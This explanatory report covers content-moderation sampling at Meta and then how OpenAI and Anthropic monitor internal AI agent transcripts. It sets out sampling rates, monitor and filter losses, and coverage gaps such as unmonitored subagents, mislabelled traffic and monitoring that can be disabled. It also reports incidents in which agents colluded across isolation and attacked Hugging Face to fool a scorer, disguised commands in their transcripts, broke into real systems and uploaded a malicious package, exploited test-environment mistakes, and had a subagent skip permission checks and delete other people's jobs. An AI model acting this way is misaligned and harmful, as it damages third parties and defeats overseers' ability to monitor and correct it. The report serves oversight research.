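In Facebook's sample, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to appear than a post with one. The sample can therefore easily miss a video like the original Christchurch broadcast, which had 4,000 views. If a platform has 10 billion views a day and samples 4,000 of them, the chance that the sample includes any of the broadcast's views is about 1 in 600. A low prevalence figure would therefore have been no evidence that Facebook could detect such a video. The review queue also favours posts that spread quickly, so posts with small audiences are less likely both to reach a reviewer and to appear in the sample.

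Some serious harm happens in messages that only one person receives. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent the US clearing house for child exploitation reports more than 660,000 reports involving inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes adults soliciting sexual images from a child. Even if Meta counted each of these messages as a view, they would barely change a percentage calculated over everything people see. The company also can't sample messages to label where end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read them.

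Other harms are hard to recognise without hearing from the person they affect. Facebook's first published estimate of the prevalence of bullying and harassment, in 2021, was 14 to 15 views in every 10,000. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021), this covered only cases that Facebook could judge without further information, such as a user's report. An insult that only the victim and their classmates understand would not be counted.

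A global average also hides hate speech in small languages. If a language accounts for 0.5 percent of views and 2 percent of those views are of hate speech, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the global rate, which is no more than the width of the ranges Facebook often publishes. According to the documents in Haugen's complaints, Facebook lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, so much anti-Muslim content was never flagged or acted on, and its rate of action on hate speech in Afghanistan was worryingly low. A separate sample for each language would reveal such gaps if the reviewers could read that language.

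### Meta's change in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations instead of looking for every kind. Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes the announcement as requiring "much higher confidence" before the filters removed anything. Meta said it was making too many mistakes. In December 2024, it was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. It turned off some inaccurate systems, raised thresholds on others and sometimes required several layers of review before removal. It continued to hide some less severe content, such as bullying, from teenagers without waiting for reports.

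Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told Fortune (2025) that the company's new reliance on user reports was more worrying than the end of its fact-checking programme, which had received most of the attention. He cited self-harm, bullying and harassment as examples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that Meta could halt enforcement in 97 percent of key policy areas. EFF, a digital rights group that has long criticised wrongful removals, thought less automated flagging and more staff for appeals were good ideas in theory, but condemned Meta's simultaneous changes to its hate speech rules.

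User reports work best when the people who see a post object to it. In a group whose members share hateful views, perhaps nobody will. The old filters could flag a post in such a group without a complaint, so the change probably widened the blind spot there.

Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Spam removals halved, from 730 million to 366 million. By the second quarter, Meta said it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent, but as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes.

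Precision is a better test because it doesn't improve just because a company removes less. Meta's *Precision* explains that staff label a sample of the posts the company has acted on. In the third quarter of 2025, the first for which Meta published global figures, precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision was estimated at between 80 and 90 percent in December 2024, so if that estimate is comparable, removals have become somewhat more accurate.

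Meta also says that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how staff label samples |
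| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The rate roughly tripled in eighteen months, but because the labelling changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was real. Part of it was a side effect of the new policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further rise that spring to the company's changes to reduce mistakes. Better detection has lowered some other rates. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta attributes to language models.

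The hate speech figures are harder to interpret. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that Facebook cut its hate speech removals by 79 percent with little or no effect on prevalence, and argues that this should not be possible. The institute reasons that either Meta had been removing posts nobody would have seen, or prevalence fails to measure what people see.

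Prevalence could also have stayed flat because the old system caught so little hate speech. Suppose removals had only ever prevented about 5 percent of hate speech views, as the leaked estimates suggest. Ending 79 percent of those removals would then raise prevalence by about 4 percent, for instance from 0.050 to 0.052 percent, which is too small a change to show in the published ranges.

The January rule changes further complicate the comparison. Meta now allows some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to prohibit, so they no longer count as violations however many people see them. SMEX, another digital rights group, argues that the figures for early 2025 therefore probably don't reflect what was happening on Meta's platforms. Labelling posts sampled from before and after the changes under both sets of rules would separate the effect of the new rules from that of weaker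 detection.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would move its own reports to the same schedule in 2026.

The Act doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could report only the share of automated removals that it later reversed. That share depends on how many users appeal. Neither it nor even a careful estimate of precision, such as Facebook's 91 percent, covers posts the software left up.

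If regulators interpreted accuracy as both precision and recall, platforms would have to label a sample of the posts they leave up. Sampling by risk group, as YouTube does, would make this cheaper than simple random sampling. The Act already requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by language, which could expose a classifier that works well in German but badly in Maltese. But the requirement covers only the official languages of EU member states, so it would not reveal a missing classifier for Hindi or Bengali.

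## How AI developers choose which transcripts people read

AI developers face the same problem with their own AI agents, models that run software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Each agent's session produces a transcript, a record of what it read, wrote and did. Developers want to find the transcripts in which an agent was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging a safety test. People who see a hateful post may report it, but the only person in a position to report a transcript is the employee who set the task, and that employee may never read it.

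*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concentrates on OpenAI and Anthropic because GovAI knew of no other developer that had published information about its offline monitoring. An offline monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted, so it can discover harm but can't prevent it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes such a pipeline in three stages. An AI monitor reads the transcripts, a second automated stage filters and summarises what the monitor flagged, and a small team of people reviews a minority of the remaining cases.

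### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described its system for monitoring internal coding agents. A strong model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's chain of thought, and grades the severity of anything suspicious. The more serious cases go to people. The monitor usually finishes within about 30 minutes of the session's end.

In its first five months, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions, according to IT Brief UK, a trade publication. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately works towards a hidden goal. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the about 1,000 sessions that triggered moderate alerts. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke or attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

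That is roughly 45 alerts a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of sessions went to people.

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring misses less than 0.1 percent of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. This is excellent coverage, but 0.1 percent of 50 million sessions would be 50,000, fifty times the number of moderate alerts. An employee with an unusual setup may also be doing unusual work, so these sessions could be riskier than average.

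The figure covers only internal coding traffic. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

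In another case, which OpenAI disclosed in September, the monitor flagged an agent's problematic behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic applies its strongest monitoring to only a sample of transcripts, and the sampling rate depends on the type of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's summary of Anthropic's report of the same name, lists the rates. The last column of the table follows from these rates if Anthropic picks transcripts independently and at random.

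| Type of traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined | Similar transcripts needed for at least an even chance that the monitor examines one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% | 1 |
| Actions with significant effects, by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 3 |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14 |
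| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 347 |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 3,500 |

The monitor in the "output only" rows is Claude Opus 4.6, and the other monitor is the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The types overlap, so both monitors may examine parts of the same session. Coverage in the first row is incomplete despite the 100 percent figure, because that monitor doesn't see the prompt. If an agent deletes a folder, its output may not show whether the user asked it to.

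Sorting traffic by type is already a crude form of risk scoring, because the type determines how likely a monitor is to read a transcript at all. The order is sensible, since a coding agent that can change files or start jobs can do more damage than a model that only answers questions. But a transcript in the bottom group has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being read and scored by a monitor, however harmful it is. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

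Sampling works better against behaviour that recurs. A monitor that samples 0.2 percent of sessions would almost certainly not examine something an agent did once, but if the agent did it in 1,000 sessions, the monitor would have an 86 percent chance of examining at least one of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases part of Anthropic's safety case as the claim that, to succeed at serious sabotage even once, a model would have to think about it so often that Anthropic would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz is sceptical because Anthropic did not notice that models in some of its evaluations had open internet access until it went back and looked. The argument also assumes that the monitor recognises the behaviour in at least one of the transcripts it examines, and a larger sample won't help if the monitor makes the same mistake every time.

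### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the company's researchers read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, compiled these figures from two Anthropic publications. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million overall.

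A second-stage filter between the monitors and the researchers selects transcripts and summarises the ones it keeps. Like the summaries of user activity described earlier, one summary can cover many transcripts, so the researchers may learn something about more than the 50 they read. But the filter still makes far more decisions than they do. If one in 10,000 of the flagged transcripts it sets aside were harmful, it would miss about 10 harmful transcripts a week.

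Both developers send people about 50 cases a week. As at U.S. Bank, the number may reflect how many cases their staff have time to read. If the least suspicious of the 50 are still often worth reading, the filter is probably too strict.

A small review team can also fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to review at 50 a week. They think reviewers could probably speed up in an emergency, but doubt that would be enough in a severe one. In normal conditions, Anthropic says, reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript.

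### Why losses multiply

Losses compound from stage to stage here, as they do in legal review. The following rates are illustrative and do not come from either developer.

| Stage | Share of harmful transcripts that get through | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor examines the transcript | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 720 |
| The filter keeps it | 70% | 504 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 90% | 454 |

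The pipeline's recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45 percent, although no single stage loses more than 30 percent of what reaches it. Improving the weakest stage helps most. Recall would rise to 58 percent if the filter kept 90 percent instead of 70, but only to 51 percent if the monitor's rate rose from 80 to 90 percent.

Two of these rates are easy to get wrong. The first is coverage, which here means the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor examines, while developers publish the share of all traffic it examines. If a monitor examines 99.9 percent of traffic, but a tenth of the harmful transcripts come from custom setups it doesn't reach, coverage is 90 percent.

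The filter's rate has to be the share of harmful transcripts it keeps among those the monitor flagged, and testing the filter separately does not measure this. Suppose a developer builds 100 harmful transcripts and tests each stage on all of them. The monitor flags 80 and the filter keeps 70. If the filter rejects all 20 transcripts that the monitor missed, 70 will get through both stages. If it rejects none of those 20, only 50 will. To find the actual number, the developer has to send the transcripts through the stages in order and count how many come out.

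Monitors that work side by side can catch more harmful transcripts than either would alone, because a transcript goes to the next stage if either monitor flags it. If one monitor catches 80 percent of harmful transcripts and another catches 50 percent of what the first missed, together they catch 90 percent. Anthropic's two monitors overlap in this way on some traffic. The gain is smaller if the monitors tend to miss the same transcripts, which is a real possibility when both are versions of Claude.

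### What the published catch rates leave out

Developers test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff create to include the kinds of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. They count how many the monitor flags. Charnock and colleagues cite catch rates above 80 percent at Anthropic.

GovAI objects that this count stops at the first flag, while later filters can still discard the transcript. In the illustration above, the monitor also catches 80 percent of the attacks it examines, but the filter discards or the reviewer misses more than a third of those, so a person recognises only about 50 percent of the attacks examined.

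Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that it did not extensively evaluate the summarisation and human review stages. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, add that Anthropic occasionally updates its filters without measuring the effect on recall. This is risky because a stricter filter can raise reviewers' precision while discarding more harmful transcripts.

OpenAI offered a different kind of evidence, saying that its monitor had flagged every session employees separately reported, as well as others they had not. GovAI replies that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful sessions and employees report the 50 most blatant. A monitor that flags those 50 and 150 of the other harmful sessions matches every report, yet its recall is 20 percent. The match would be much stronger evidence if employees came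 across harmful sessions at random. OpenAI's evidence does show that the monitor catches more than employees do alone, which is a reason to run it, but not how much the monitor misses.

No real case has appeared at OpenAI's highest severity level in tens of millions of sessions. This could mean that no scheming occurred, or that some did and the monitor rated it less severe.

Little is known about the human reviewers at the end of either pipeline. OpenAI has listed reliability standards for them as future work, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of review at Anthropic, which checks training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Automated monitors flag environments where a model could earn the reward by cheating, and a person then decides whether the flag is right. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving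 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The workload may have contributed to reviewers dismissing correct flags. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could fix them. In April, it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for faults ranging from opportunities to cheat to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Some cases are therefore lost at this last stage of review, but Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags reviewers had dismissed.

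GovAI recommends that developers publish three rates that together would fill most of the gap:

1. the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to a person;
3. the share of those that the reviewer escalates.

The second rate combines the monitor and the filter, so multiplying all three rates would estimate the whole pipeline's recall. Anthropic has published much of the data needed for the first rate, but only the monitor's part of the second. GovAI also wants developers to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Realism matters most for the estimate, because every rate will be too high if staff write cruder attacks than a capable agent would carry out.

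### METR's test of Anthropic's coverage

Some of the strongest evidence about coverage comes from outside the companies. In early 2026, Anthropic let a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring to find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.

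Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report described offline monitoring of the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and METR found that this monitoring did not cover other traffic. It also missed all subagent calls. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task, so much of an employee's work in Claude Code could have gone unexamined even with monitoring on. A bug caused the subagent gap, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

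METR also found that the system could mislabel the source of traffic from an internal agent, which made a monitor much less likely to examine it. Any pipeline that sorts traffic by type has this weakness, and a better monitor would not correct it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* also mentions cloud jobs that ran entirely outside the monitoring, but adds that the models were still comically bad at some of the tasks needed to exploit such weaknesses.

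Monitors can also be deceived and may share blind spots with the agents they watch, so a pipeline with high coverage may still catch little.

Anthropic has since widened its coverage. The sampling rates in its August report apply to many kinds of traffic besides Claude Code. On August 31 it announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also said its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only used automated review on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

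According to the August report, monitoring did not cover all agent use and could be disabled in simple ways. A fault can also create a new gap in coverage without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

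The METR exercise was small. One person examined some of the systems, and METR does not mention testing what happens after a monitor raises a flag. That leaves the filter and the reviewers, the stages on which Anthropic has published the least evidence, without an outside test.

### Cheap monitors first, strong monitors second

OpenAI has a strong model read nearly all its internal coding sessions. But running the most capable monitors on everything is expensive, so developers often run a cheaper monitor on most traffic and save the stronger one for transcripts that look risky. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts. A strong monitor costs 10 cents per transcript and flags 90 percent of the harmful ones it reads. A cheap monitor costs a tenth of a cent per transcript and sends 2 percent of all transcripts to the strong one, including 70 percent of the harmful ones. Running the strong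 monitor on everything would cost $100,000, while using the cheap one first would cost $3,000 in total.

| Method | Cost | Harmful transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor reads everything | $100,000 | 90% |
| Cheap monitor first, then the strong one | $3,000 | 63% |
| Strong monitor reads a random 3 percent | $3,000 | 2.7% |

For a developer with $3,000 to spend, the two-step method is clearly the best. But the strong monitor can't catch the 30 percent that the cheap monitor misses, because it never receives those transcripts. If the cheap monitor can't detect some kind of harm at all, the two-step method will find none of it, and even the random 3 percent would do better.

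Anthropic used this approach to search its old records for cases in which a model had reached the internet during testing. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and cut the number to 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic says the search found the four incidents it already knew about, which is reassuring, although four cases make a very small test.

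The first scan suited that search because a model that reaches a website usually leaves an address in the transcript. Sabotage has no such marker, and an agent that quietly weakens a safety test may write code that looks like an ordinary mistake. A scan that uses little compute is more likely to miss it.

The information a monitor can read may matter as much as its capability. In METR experiments that Charnock and colleagues cite, giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent. A developer on a tight budget might therefore do better giving a cheaper monitor the full transcript than giving an expensive one only part of it. This advantage lasts only as long as agents' written reasoning reliably reflects what they are doing.

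### What embedded evaluators could check

An outsider with access only to a finished model can't check which transcripts people read, because that depends on how the developer has set up its internal systems. METR called the labelling flaw at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised to host them continuously.

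Charnock and colleagues list what these evaluators could examine. To check coverage, evaluators could send test traffic through the live pipeline to see whether a monitor picks it up, and inspect the rules that assign traffic to monitors. They could also check whether transcripts are complete, since a monitor can't flag activity that wasn't recorded. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the records. To check accuracy, evaluators could rerun the developer's tests and see whether they get the same catch rates.

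Such access would add most at the later stages. Evaluators could count how many flagged transcripts the filter discards and reread some of them, which would give the first outside estimate of what it loses. They could also look up how reviewers handled past flags and how long each one waited. Charnock and colleagues want this access to be continuous because developers change their monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. It will be expensive, as the AI-assisted analysis in the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing credits.

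Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole pipeline. A developer would plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, throughout its agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has already planted failures in real transcripts to test one automated monitor from each developer, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. If the developer included activity that no monitor covers, the test would also count coverage gaps as misses. The results would probably still be too optimistic, since human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

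## AI incidents found outside the normal review queue

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several serious incidents that nobody had found by reviewing flagged transcripts. Anthropic found some of its cases only because OpenAI had published one, and another was discovered because an agent deleted other people's work. In almost all of these incidents, the transcripts had dropped out at the first stage of the pipeline, before any monitor scored them.

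### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident, based on six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

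OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. It had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so their report doesn't show whether staff could have acted on those signs sooner.

These transcripts were unscored because OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations. OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Turning off those classifiers made sense, since blocking actions would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts a person would not have affected it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that guardrails the company uses in production would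 have detected the incident as unsafe.

OpenAI's coverage figure of more than 99.9 percent can still be true, because it counts only internal coding sessions. Including the evaluations would hardly have changed it. If the monitor read 99.9 percent of 50 million coding sessions and none of 50,000 evaluation runs, its combined coverage would be 99.8 percent. The figure counts every session equally, so it can be high even if the unread sessions include every one in which OpenAI told a highly capable model to attack something and removed its usual safeguards.

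Some agents learned to disguise their commands in their own transcripts, so monitoring the runs would not have guaranteed an accurate picture. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, though always on a small scale. They also had trouble getting a full set of transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in their second report to OpenAI, the company invited them back in mid-August and gave them a more complete set.

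Besides extending its monitoring to such evaluations, OpenAI plans tighter network controls, regular automated security tests and better alerts, according to its technical report.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether models had reached the internet during its own cybersecurity evaluations, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs, six of which (about one in 23,500) involved a break-in at a real organisation.

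All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

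The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had gone about three months without noticing. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed either. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for searching before any victim complained, but a competitor's disclosure prompted the search.

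The search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant material, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the overlooked set, which included the break-in, in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model gained administrator access to an outside party's system and stopped only when it ran out of its computing budget.

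The January transcript therefore went unscored twice. Anthropic had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and the July search for this kind of incident never examined it. Sampling was unlikely to catch any of the four incidents, which together involved seven runs. At the 0.2 percent rate that Anthropic used for much of its tool-using traffic, a monitor would have had about a 1.4 percent chance of examining even one of the seven.

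Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now also asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model explicitly what is in scope, and to watch each run live.

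### Contractor conversations without classifiers or logs

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its safeguards against biological weapons did not work on any of this traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers flagged.

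Turning off the logging made the fault much harder to notice, because the records of a system with no working classifiers look like those of a system with no harmful conversations. But some of these workers were supposed to provoke harmful answers, so having no flags at all should have looked suspicious. A weekly count of flags from each source of traffic might have exposed the fault within weeks.

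Anthropic still had the conversations and could score them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
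| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they read, though a handful could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, length matters because Anthropic expects that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

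The Next Web's account does not mention anyone reading transcripts that Sonnet 5 left unflagged. If nobody did, the review has selective labels, and its result depends on Sonnet 5's recall, the share of relevant transcripts it flags. Anthropic could easily estimate recall from the red-teaming conversations by taking those in which workers deliberately asked for dangerous biological information and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged. The estimate might be too high, because a real attacker would probably be less obvious than a red-teamer.

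The red-teaming group also needs more than a light check. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If 10 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts came from such people, and staff drew their 30 from those 378, there is about a 43 percent chance that they read none of the 10. Reading all 378 would have removed this doubt with little effort.

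The classifiers' failure also affected Anthropic's published risk assessment. Its February 2026 Risk Report had not covered these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

In April 2026, an outside tip exposed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been available for roughly two weeks.

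### The agents that deleted other people's jobs

Anthropic could rescore the contractors' conversations because it had kept them. In another incident, it had no monitoring record to review. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many jobs, which are programs running or waiting to run on the cluster.

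Anthropic learned about the agents because people noticed that the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record.

The discovery depended on the damage being obvious. If a subagent had copied a sensitive file or slightly changed an experiment, nobody would have had a reason to look. A better monitor could not have found it afterwards either, because there was no transcript to check. Coverage therefore depends first on logging, since a developer that stores every transcript can correct a gap in monitoring later, at least for harms that are still worth discovering, but cannot review transcripts it never stored.

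Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the permission checks. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weak safeguards. But its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources, according to the company's report, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

### The scan of 481 million transcripts

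After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic ran the much wider two-stage search described earlier. It covered 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subagent logs. Anthropic says the search found "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

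The search was itself a triage pipeline, with its own chances to lose a harmful transcript.

| Step | Transcripts that went on | What the step could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to search | 481 million | Activity that nobody logged, and collections that Anthropic left out |
| Scanning for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | Harm that left no recognisable web or internet address |
| Review by Claude | The four known incidents, and nothing new as severe | Harm that Claude judged to be harmless or minor |

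The scan for internet access excluded about 472 million transcripts, or 98 percent. If one in 10 million of those contained a serious incident, the search would have missed about 47. Checking for such rare incidents by reading a random sample would be impractical, because staff would have to read about 7 million transcripts for an even chance of finding one. They would learn more about what the scan misses by planting test transcripts in the collection, with varying kinds of internet access and amounts of evidence.

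The four known incidents served as a small test of the search's recall, R, which is the chance that it finds any given incident. If the incidents are independent, the chance that it finds all four is R⁴. This is 5 percent when R is about 0.47, so finding all four only rules out a recall below about 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out a recall below 90 percent, the search would have to find 29 out of 29.

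Even 47 percent is too generous, because the four incidents were not a random sample of all incidents. The same partner had built all four exercises, and each involved the same kind of fault. Anthropic also already knew about the incidents from earlier searches for internet access when it designed the wider search. One incident involved four separate runs, so a search that recognises only half of such runs would still find at least one of the four 94 percent of the time.

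The search gives some evidence that there aren't many more incidents like these. If its recall really was 47 percent and five similar incidents remained in the collection, the chance of missing all five would be about 4 percent, again assuming that they are independent. But if the five shared a feature that the search could not detect, it would miss all of them.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic did find some. When it ran monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations, it found models exploiting various mistakes in how staff had set up the test environments, although none had compromised an outside system. The search did not cover harm that doesn't involve the internet. Even if Anthropic had logged the subagent that deleted other people's jobs, the search would have missed it unless its transcript contained an internet address.

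METR is investigating the four break-ins separately. Its agreement initially gives it eight weeks of access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Were these failures of configuration or of scoring?

In its July account, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company had run the models without their usual safeguards, in an environment that should have been sealed, and it said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the models' actions. OpenAI likewise says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident. On this view, the scoring systems were good enough, but the developers had failed to connect them.

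Gaps in coverage largely explain why nobody saw the transcripts. A more accurate score would not have helped with evaluations that no monitor covered, contractor traffic whose flags reached no reviewer, or an agent that left no log. The remedy was to extend coverage, which is usually easier than making a monitor more accurate.

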